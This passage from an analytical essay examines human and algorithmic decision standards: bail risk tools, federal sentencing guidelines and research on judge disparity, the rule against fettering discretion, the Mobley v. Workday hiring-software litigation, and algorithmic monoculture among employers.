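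One objection is that the proposal holds algorithms to a standard that judges have never had to meet, since nobody required proof that unaided judges predict well before letting them set bail. The Wisconsin court similarly observed that officials had long made treatment and supervision decisions by intuition or habit. If a tool would improve on that, delaying it also harms people. Albright cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that letting a predictive algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42 per cent with no rise in crime.

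This is a good reason to keep the burden of proof reasonable, but it does not justify dropping it. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what an algorithm would achieve if it decided alone. Kentucky's judges did not decide as that algorithm would, and in Dane County the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge. An agency therefore cannot assume that its judges, using its tool, will achieve what another algorithm might achieve by itself. Green's requirement need not mean years of waiting, because a trial like Dane County's can produce the missing evidence while half of the cases already use the tool.

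### Do judges know something the score does not?

Defenders of human oversight reply to Green that judges have facts the score lacks. The PSA counts convictions and missed court dates, but it can't account for a threat the defendant made on the way into court, or a sister in the courtroom who offers him a place to stay. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases for such reasons, and encouraged them to override it.

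The Dane County result gives this reply some support, because the judge had information besides the PSA and did better than its recommendations. But the table the county chose for turning scores into recommendations often recommended cash bail where the judge did not impose it. If the table was too strict, a judge could do better by being more lenient with everyone, without using any extra information. A fairer test would compare the judge with a version of the table that recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it.

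The Kentucky evidence is harder to reconcile with the reply. Judges there overrode the recommendation for most low- and moderate-risk defendants, and it is implausible that most of those defendants had unusual circumstances. Judges learned nothing new about any defendant from the 2011 law, yet it changed their decisions in about 15 of every 100 such cases. If they had been requiring money in those cases because of particular facts, those facts would still have been there after the law. It seems more likely that judges made many of the overrides because they disagreed with the legislature's threshold or feared blame. In Virginia, judges who were lenient towards young defendants were relying on age, which the score already included, but they interpreted it differently.

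So the reply is probably true of some overrides and false of many. It may also be true of some judges and not others, since an average can hide a few who use extra information well among many who do not. To find out, a court needs to check whether the people a judge treats as exceptions really are exceptional. This is easy when the judge releases someone against the tool's recommendation, because the court can see what happens next, but much harder when the judge jails someone the tool would have released.

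Comparing judges can get round this if the court assigns cases to them at random. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants with the same score, all recommended for release. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, 3 of the extra 20 people fail. That is 15 per cent, the same rate as among the other 60, so the strict judge has jailed 20 people who were no riskier than those released. If the lenient judge had seen 15 failures instead of 12, 6 of the extra 20 would have failed, or 30 per cent. The strict judge would then have spotted something that the score did not reflect.

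## Sentencing guidelines and the case for uniform standards

American judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes long before courts had risk scores. Since November 1987, federal judges have used a decision aid on paper, the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which turn the facts of a crime and the offender's record into a range of months in prison. The guidelines were intended to set a uniform standard, with the same criteria and thresholds for like cases whoever decides them. Judges had to follow them in most cases until 2005, but since then have only had to consider them. Researchers have measured how much sentences depended on the judge before the guidelines, while they were binding, and after they stopped being binding.

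### Judge Frankel's complaint

Before 1987, Congress usually set a maximum sentence for a crime and left the rest to the judge, and appeal courts hardly ever reviewed the judge's choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called such powers "terrifying and intolerable for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law" in *Criminal Sentences* (1973). *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) recounts one of his examples, the sentencing of draft evaders. Some judges gave them the maximum, while others gave almost no prison time to those who had broken the law on principle. Frankel thought it did not matter which judges were right, because they all claimed to speak for the same community and could not all be doing so.

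Frankel also helped to organise an experiment, published in 1974, in which 50 federal judges received identical case files and proposed sentences. For one offender, the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. The disagreement was spread across the whole group. But the judges replied by post without meeting a defendant. They also made different assumptions about how soon a parole board would release someone, which may explain part of the gap.

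Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Its supporters included liberals who objected to unequal treatment and conservatives who thought judges were too lenient. One of its main aims was to avoid "unwarranted" disparities among defendants with similar records who had committed similar crimes. Congress never defined that word, so a new agency, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, had to work out which differences between offenders should count. The Act also abolished parole for people sentenced under the new system.

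### From a crime to a range of months

The guidelines use a table with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. The judge starts from a base level for the crime and adds or subtracts levels for circumstances such as the amount stolen or the offender's role. Earlier convictions determine the category. The box where the level and the category meet gives the sentencing range.

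Suppose a crime has a base level of 10. The judge adds four levels for the size of the theft and subtracts two because the offender has accepted responsibility, for a total of 12. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives a range at level 12 of 10 to 16 months for someone with little or no criminal record, and 30 to 37 months for someone in the highest criminal-history category. Under the 1984 Act, the top of a range may exceed the bottom by no more than six months or 25 per cent, whichever is greater.

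Sentencing under guidelines is a semi-structured problem in Gorry and Scott Morton's sense. Rules turn the facts into a range, but somebody has to establish the facts and choose a sentence. While the guidelines were binding, judges had little choice. They could go outside the range if the case had features that the Commission had not adequately considered, or below it if the prosecutor requested this because the defendant had helped to convict other people.

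### Booker and the move to advice

Under the binding guidelines, a judge's own findings could add years to a sentence. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute. The guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months on the facts the jury had found. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge sentenced Booker to 30 years.

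In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Bissonnette (2006), in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker*, explains that the problem was *requiring* judges to increase sentences because of facts that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines "effectively advisory". Judges still had to consult them, though the Court did not explain what consulting meant. The Court expected the advisory system to continue promoting uniform sentences.

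*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) describes three decisions in 2007 that made the guidelines' advice weaker. *Rita* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it is unreasonable, and required them to defer to the trial judge. *Kimbrough* let judges leave the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy, even if nothing about the defendant was unusual. In a 2010 survey, 75 per cent of federal trial judges thought the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 per cent preferred the binding one.

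The Commission revises the guidelines in a yearly cycle with public comment, and its amendments take effect unless Congress blocks them. Judges used to calculate the range, then consider the manual's list of reasons for departing from it, then weigh the broader factors in the sentencing statute. In November 2025 the Commission removed the second step because judges had increasingly skipped it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). The range remains the "starting point and initial benchmark", according to Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines*.

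Meixner (2026), in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, objects that this change also removed all guidance on a defendant's background, such as a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. Meixner also criticises the old guidance, which told judges to disregard such things in most cases. But without any guidance, one judge may treat a violent childhood as a reason for mercy and another may ignore it, which is the kind of difference Frankel complained about.

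The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) makes more modest changes, deleting 26 of the 298 adjustments for particular features of a crime because none of the 26 had applied to anyone in five years. The Commission set the amendments to take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervened.

A pending case, *Beaird v. United States*, could matter more for uniformity. The Supreme Court heard it on 13 October 2026. The issue is whether courts must still defer to the Commission's commentary on its own guidelines (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen, 2026, *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary*). If they need not, courts in different places may read the same guideline differently. Bantz (2026) reports in *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* that the justices seemed sceptical of ending the deference.

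### How much depended on the judge

Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over enough cases each judge should receive about the same mix of crimes and offenders. If one judge's average sentence is longer than a colleague's by more than chance would explain, the two judges probably sentence similar cases differently.

Anderson and colleagues used this method in 26 court offices. They counted an acquittal or a dismissed case as a sentence of zero, because courts assign cases, not convictions. In 1986–87, just before the guidelines, the expected difference between two judges in the same office was 4.9 months, or about 17 per cent of the average sentence of 29 months. In 1988–93 it was 3.9 months, or about 11 per cent of a longer average of 35 months. The drop was about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

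The guidelines may not have caused all of the change. They applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell outside them. Congress had also introduced severe minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. The researchers also did not measure time served. Parole boards had used a similar table before 1987, and may already have evened out some of the differences between judges.

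Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, compared 1984–85 with 1994–95 and also found a decline. According to Yang, the judge accounted for 2.32 per cent of the variation in sentences in the first period and 1.24 per cent in the second. Most of the variation is bound to come from the crimes, since federal crimes range from minor thefts to murder, but the judge's small share can still mean a few extra months in prison.

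*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2014) found that disparity between judges doubled after *Booker*, using data that linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. In the 2013 draft, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. Newer judges, who had never worked under the binding rules, seemed to follow the guidelines less closely.

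The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 143,589 cases sentenced by 413 judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. It leaves out cases in which the judge had little choice, for example because a minimum sentence set by Congress was higher than the guideline range. For each judge, the Commission calculated how far sentences were above or below the bottom of the range on average, as a percentage, and then compared judges in the same city.

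The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) reports that the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges grew from 18.2 percentage points just after *Booker* to 27.6 in 2011–17. For a sentencing range that starts at 50 months, a gap of 27.6 points is almost 14 months. The gap widened over this time in 25 of the 30 cities. Differences between regions grew too, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020).

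| Study | What it measures | Before the guidelines | Binding guidelines | Advisory guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Expected difference between two judges | 4.9 months (17 per cent) | 3.9 months (11 per cent) | Not covered |
| Hofer and colleagues | Share of variation due to the judge | 2.32 per cent | 1.24 per cent | Not covered |
| Yang | Effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | Not covered | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
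| U.S. Sentencing Commission | Standard deviation among judges in a city | Not covered | Not covered | 5.8 points, rising to 8.3 |

The first and third rows use different scales, but a rough conversion is possible. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, the expected difference between two judges is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. Yang's figures then correspond to expected differences of about 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after the 2007 decisions. The 6.0 months is higher than the 4.9 months before the guidelines existed, but the two studies used different cases and courts, and a gap in months also grows when sentences get longer.

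All four studies probably understate how much the judge matters to a particular defendant, because they mainly measure judges' general severity. Suppose one judge gives six years for a certain drug crime and two for a certain fraud, and a colleague does the reverse. If they see equal numbers of both, each averages four years, and comparing their averages shows no disparity. Yet every defendant would get a sentence three times as long from one judge as from the other. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call differences in general severity "level noise" and differences in how judges respond to particular cases "pattern noise".

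### The case for one standard

The oldest argument for uniform sentencing is that justice requires treating like cases alike, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adds that different cases deserve different treatment, and that the principle is empty until someone says which similarities matter. People can disagree about whether an offender's age or upbringing should matter, but hardly anyone would argue that the identity of the judge should. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the American attorney general, called it repugnant that a punishment should depend on which judge a case happened to come before.

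Differences between judges can wrong the person who gets the longer sentence, even when that sentence is defensible. Suppose anything from four to six years would be defensible for a crime, and one woman gets five years while someone else gets four for the same crime. The court can't tell her that she deserved the extra year. It can only say that she came before a stricter judge, which is a poor reason to keep someone in prison. A sceptic might reply that she is no worse off because someone else got less than they deserved, but that holds only if we know that five years is the right sentence.

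A published standard also lets people know what to expect. Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that officials who ignore their own announced rules undermine law itself, because people can no longer use the rules to guide what they do. For a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty, a range of 10 to 16 months is much more useful than a statutory maximum of 20 years.

Another argument for guidelines is that they go through public and congressional review, while a trial judge's private habits do not. Every judge has a standard, even if only a habit of giving about five years for a certain kind of robbery. Otis (2008), in *From Apprendi to Booker to Gall and Kimbrough*, complains that before 1984 judges sentenced according to their own temperament, experience or even mood. The Sentencing Commission has seven voting members, at least three of them judges and no more than four from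 one party. It has to publish its proposals, and Congress can reject them.

Finally, a written standard makes mistakes easier to find. An appeal court has little to examine if a judge explains only that eight years seemed right. But if the judge recorded a first offender in the highest category of criminal history, the court can see the error and correct it. A shared standard also lets outsiders test the rules themselves. Researchers can study how the sentencing table affects young offenders as a group, whereas without a table they would have to investigate the unwritten habits of a few hundred judges one by one.

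### When everyone makes the same mistake

Treating people alike is not the same as treating them correctly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate the two kinds of failure. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of judgments that ought to be identical. When we measure error by its square, as statisticians often do, the two add up:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 5 years. Two judges each hear half of the cases, and one gives 4 years while the other gives 8. Their errors are −1 and 3, so the mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Their average sentence is 6 years, so the bias is 1 year. Each judge is 2 years from that average, so the variance is 4. The squared bias plus the variance equals the mean squared error (1 + 4 = 5).

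| Policy | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, giving 4 and 8 years | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Everyone gets 6 years | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone gets 8 years | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A uniform sentence of 6 years removes the noise, leaves the bias unchanged and cuts the mean squared error to a fifth. A uniform sentence of 8 years also removes the noise, but it gives every defendant the harsher judge's error. In this example, a uniform sentence improves on the two judges if it is within √5 (about 2.2) years of the right one, which means between 2.8 and 7.2 years. A uniform standard can therefore be wrong and still reduce error, but it has to be closer to the right sentence than the worst judge is.

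The guidelines have contained shared errors of this kind. In fraud cases, the offence level depends on how much money the victims lost. The Commission had not adjusted the loss thresholds for inflation in more than ten years, so the same real loss gradually led to a longer sentence in every federal court. Mondaq's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments raise the lowest threshold from 6,500 to 9,000 dollars. Someone who caused a loss of 6,600 dollars used to receive a two-level increase and now would not. For a first offender otherwise at level 7, that increase changes the range from 0–6 months to 4–10 months.

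Comparing judges would never have revealed this error, since they all used the same thresholds. An advantage of a shared standard is that the Commission could correct the error for everyone with one amendment, but people had already been serving the extra months for years.

The same arithmetic supports the critics who think the growth in disparity since *Booker* may be good. Suppose the binding rule was the uniform 8 in the table, and *Booker* let one of the two judges go down to 4. The variance would rise from 0 to 4, but the mean squared error would fall from 9 to 5. Law360 quotes the objection that disparity has mostly come from judges trying to be more lenient than "overly severe guidelines". VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* gives this some support. Philadelphia had the largest gap between judges in the Commission's study, 63.8 per cent, and much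 of it came from judges who were far more lenient than the city average.

We cannot tell from the disparity studies whether this happened, because there is no agreed figure for the right sentence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out that noise can be measured without one, just as you can see that shots are scattered by looking at the back of a target, where the bullseye isn't visible. This is why the studies could be done at all, but it also means that they measure only noise, not bias. A legislature that reduces noise because it is easy to measure could entrench a serious bias.

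A more radical criticism is that disagreement over sentences often reflects different values rather than error. One judge may believe in deterrence and another in rehabilitation. A court in which judges differ may also be quicker to notice when an accepted punishment has become too harsh. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss this kind of objection, and answer that an institution can revise its rules for everyone when values change, so offenders need not depend on being assigned a lenient judge. This seems right for an institution that does revise its rules, but the fraud thresholds suggest that revision can be slow.

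### Justice for the individual

No sentencing table can list everything that matters about a person. Two offenders in the same box may differ in ways that any sensible person would consider, and giving them the same sentence then treats unlike cases alike. Aristotle saw this as a limit of all general rules, and thought equity should correct the law where its generality makes it go wrong. *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, a paper by federal defence lawyers, accuses the Commission of pursuing "mindless uniformity" when Congress had asked only for an end to *unwarranted* differences.

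Whether discretion helps depends on how well judges recognise differences between cases that the guidelines treat alike. Suppose the right sentences for two people in the same box of a sentencing grid are 3 and 7 years. A uniform sentence of 5 years is two years out for both, a mean squared error of 4. If judges see the difference but miss the right sentence by a year in either direction, the error is only 1. If they miss by three years, it is 9. In this example, discretion is better than the uniform sentence only if judges miss by less than two years.

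Individual justice also requires consistency. If one judge is lenient with young offenders and another is not, as could happen in Virginia, the judges are applying two different unpublished rules about youth, and their defendants get no more individual treatment than the table would give them. The table need not include every relevant fact, but a judge who relies on one it omits should be willing to see colleagues do the same.

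### Discretion that moves to the prosecutor

Rules that bind judges can increase the power of people who act earlier in a case. If a crime carries a minimum of ten years under one charge and five under another, the prosecutor who chooses the charge largely determines the sentence. Anderson and colleagues note that police have similar power in drug cases, because an undercover officer can decide how much to buy and the offence level depends on the quantity. In 8.5 per cent of Connecticut cases in 1994, judges went below the guideline range because the defendant had helped prosecutors. In eastern Pennsylvania, the figure was 49.3 per cent. Judges could give these sentences only if the prosecutor requested them, so much of the difference probably came from prosecutors' policies.

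Yang's study suggests that the problem continued after the rules stopped being binding. Prosecutors appeared to base their use of charges that carry minimum sentences on which judge had the case. If they use these charges more often in cases before lenient judges, they may be trying to even out sentences, but they are doing so through an unpublished policy that defendants cannot appeal.

This is a strong objection to standards that cover only the last decision-maker. Judges with wide discretion could at least make up for an unusually harsh charge. But the objection does not show that judges should go without a standard, since a defendant gains little when both the prosecutor and the judge are inconsistent. The better remedy is to apply published standards to charging as well, and to measure outcomes from arrest to release. Standards for software should likewise cover the person who enters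 the answers, who can influence the score, as a clerk could in the Polish job centres.

### The English rule against fettering discretion

English administrative law limits the use of uniform standards. When Parliament gives an official a discretion, the official must exercise it and may not "fetter" it by applying a fixed policy regardless of the individual case. The leading authority is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A statute allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial equipment, and the Board had a policy of refusing any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but the Board refused it a grant because they cost only about £20 each.

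The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided against the company. Lord Reid reasoned that a large department handling many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with that if the department is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The £25 threshold and the refusal could both stand as long as officials were prepared to hear an argument for an exception.

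So the rule against fettering lets officials apply a firm standard as long as they remain willing to consider exceptions. English law also protects consistency directly. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that officials must follow their published policy unless they have good reason not to.

This is a sensible test for decision support too. Suppose a council grants hardship payments to families that score at least 55, and a family scores 54 the week after a flood that the score does not include. The council may keep its threshold, but somebody with the power to make an exception has to consider the flood. Software that rejects everyone below 55, with no way to raise a new fact, would fail the test however good the threshold was. But an official who hears every applicant politely and always applies the threshold may also be rubber-stamping it, and only a check of past decisions could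 show whether any argument could have changed the result.

### A standard with a person who can depart from it

Since *Booker*, the guidelines have set a uniform standard while leaving the decision to the judge. *Gall* is an example. As a student, Brian Gall joined a group that sold ecstasy, but he left after a few months, finished his degree and started a business. He had been living lawfully for years when prosecutors charged him. The guidelines gave a range of 30 to 37 months in prison. The trial judge started from that range, decided that prison was unnecessary and imposed 36 months of probation, giving detailed reasons. An appeal court overturned the sentence, but the Supreme Court restored it.

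Because every judge first calculates the same range, others can see and measure a departure, which in Gall's case was at least 30 months. The written reasons let them see whether the judge relied on something about Gall, such as his leaving the group, or on a general dislike of prison for drug crimes. On appeal, another court can reject a bad reason. A loan officer or recruiter could work much the same way, with a shared recommendation, the power to override it, a recorded reason and a colleague who reviews appeals.

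These stages are not enough on their own, since disparity doubled while all of them were in place. One likely cause is that appeals became too weak to restrain trial judges. After *Gall*, appeal courts had to defer to trial judges who sentenced outside the range, and even before it they did little to check sentences within the range. *Sentencing Review*, written about eighteen months after *Booker*, describes how hard it was to find a single sentence within the range that an appeal court had reversed as unreasonable. Guidelines have more force in England, where courts must follow a relevant sentencing guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

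Judges may also not know how their sentences compare with those of their colleagues. *Judges on the Benchmark* proposes giving them regular feedback on the differences. According to *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, the research centre TRAC has gone further by publishing reports that compare named judges with others in the same courthouse. Private feedback seems the safer place to start, because public comparisons could push judges who fear standing out towards the average, which may itself be wrong.

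Recorded reasons are most useful when someone reads them together. A judge who keeps departing for a reason that colleagues reject is probably the problem, but if many judges depart for the same reason, the standard may be wrong. For years, the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine as severely as 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Commission itself had criticised this ratio, and *Kimbrough* confirmed that judges could sentence below the range because they disagreed with the ratio. In 2010, Congress reduced it to 18 to 1.

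## One screening tool at many employers: Mobley v. Workday

If an employer applies a uniform standard and wrongly rejects an applicant, she can still apply to another employer, which may judge her differently. But if both use the same screening software, they may make the same mistake about her. The lawsuit Mobley v. Workday concerns who is legally responsible when one tool scores applicants for many employers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software.

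Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of his examples. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company received his application at 12:55 a.m. and rejected it less than an hour later.

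Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday says that it sells software and its customers decide whom to hire. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the tools consider only job qualifications. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

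### Taking part in a decision

On 12 July 2024, Lin allowed the main part of the rewritten complaint to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. The ruling therefore settled who could be liable, but not whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional employer's function, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the company uses software or has staff read CVs. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the law by buying software to do the work.

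Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. In this case, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be.

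The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the employer has chosen the criterion, the spreadsheet only applies it, and the company that made the spreadsheet has no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin described this as participating in the decision.

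The distinction puts responsibility on whoever supplied the standard. An employer that sets its own rule can explain and change it, but may not know why a vendor's model gives someone a low score. The distinction is harder to apply when software learns from an employer's past choices, because the employer supplies the examples and the vendor supplies the method of generalising from them. It would be odd to say that such software applies the employer's rule by rote, since the employer never stated the rule and may not know what it is.

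Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. That left the claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever its purpose. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

### From one applicant to 15,000

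American age discrimination law lets people in a similar situation opt in to one lawsuit, called a collective action. On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, which allowed lawyers to notify possible members. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

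Workday argued that the collective had no members because the company does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself. Lin left open whether an applicant graded "good" would count too.

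A person belongs to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. Applicants whom the software screened only by the employer's own criteria do not qualify.

This test covers decision support as well as automated decisions. Suppose the software grades a 55-year-old "low", and a recruiter then reads her application carefully and rejects her. In Britain, the recruiter's review might be enough human involvement for the decision not to count as automated. She can still join the American case, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though she might need to prove more to receive damages. Letting her join seems right for discrimination law, since a biased recommendation can influence even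 a careful recruiter.

Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Many would fall outside the definition, for instance because the employer had not turned on the AI features. In July 2025 Lin included applicants screened by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. In December she approved a plan to notify people. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

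In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, along with a disability claim from a plaintiff with asthma who had survived cancer. HR Dive reports that she linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants defined by race, sex, age and disability (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

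Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any feature scored them. Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the software disadvantaged older applicants or anyone else.

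Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. In 2024 Lin had treated Workday as the common factor in Mobley's many rejections. But if Workday's figures are right, most of the employers the plaintiffs describe had not turned on the disputed features, so a long run of rejections is weak evidence against the software.

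A better test would compare how often applicants under and over forty reach the next stage, at employers with and without the features. Suppose 20 per cent of applicants under forty and 16 per cent of those over forty reach it at employers without the features, while the figures are 20 and 12 per cent at employers with them. The gap is four points without the features and eight with them, so the features might account for the extra four if the employers and applicants are otherwise similar. Workday says the data handed over in the case contain no ages. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating them from graduation years and work history.

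### Three American definitions

The *Mobley* ruling interprets general discrimination laws. California, New York City and Colorado also have rules specifically for automated tools, and each sets a different standard for how much a tool must influence a decision before the rules apply.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, but the state's privacy agency removed that provision, which took most decision support out of the rules. Businesses already using covered technology for important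 decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias each year and to tell candidates about them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors.

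Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including those whose output assisted the decision and could change its outcome. Lawmakers began revising the law before it took effect, so this comparison uses the 2024 text.

Suppose a program gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and an employer can use it in four ways.

| Use of the score | California | New York City | Colorado (2024 text) |
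|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects everyone below 50 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A manager rejects everyone below 50 without reading their applications | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A manager reads every application and weighs the score at 40 per cent, experience at 30 and written answers at 30 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same, but with the score at 30 per cent and experience at 40 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

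An employer can avoid being covered by the New York law by moving ten percentage points of weight from the score to experience, but the score may still decide who gets an interview. Suppose the pass mark is 60, the program's score now has a weight of 30 per cent, and an applicant gets 70 for experience and 70 for answers. Experience and answers together add 49 points to her total, so she passes only if the program gives her at least 37. The stated weights may also differ from those used in practice.

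Some evidence suggests that definitions like New York's let employers avoid being covered by the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Employers with no audit on their websites may have broken the law, but some may use no such tool, and others may have concluded that theirs did not assist decisions "substantially". Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, because the employer decides whether the definition applies. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and concluded that the unclear definition had left companies and auditors to decide for themselves what the law covered.

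Neither study counted employers who changed how they used a score to avoid the law. Weak enforcement could also explain much of the silence. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But when the state comptroller audited enforcement in December 2025, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

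### Five employers and one mistake

Even a tool that passed every audit for bias would raise another problem if many employers used it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent

If the five employers share one tool and one threshold, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, so a qualified applicant has a 20 per cent chance of being rejected everywhere. Among 10,000 qualified people who apply to all five, 2,000 would be rejected everywhere, compared with about three if the employers' errors were independent. The total number of wrongful rejections is 10,000 in both cases. An audit of any single employer would miss the difference because it would find the same 20 per cent error rate either way.

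Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can make employers worse off too, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm uses either its own method, whose errors are independent of the other's, or a more accurate algorithm that both can use.

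A simple version has one strong candidate and two weak ones. Each firm's own method ranks the strong candidate first 80 per cent of the time and last 20 per cent. The shared algorithm ranks her first 90 per cent of the time and last 10 per cent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm uses its own method | The other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own method | 48 per cent | 44 per cent |
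| This firm uses the shared algorithm | 54 per cent | 45 per cent |

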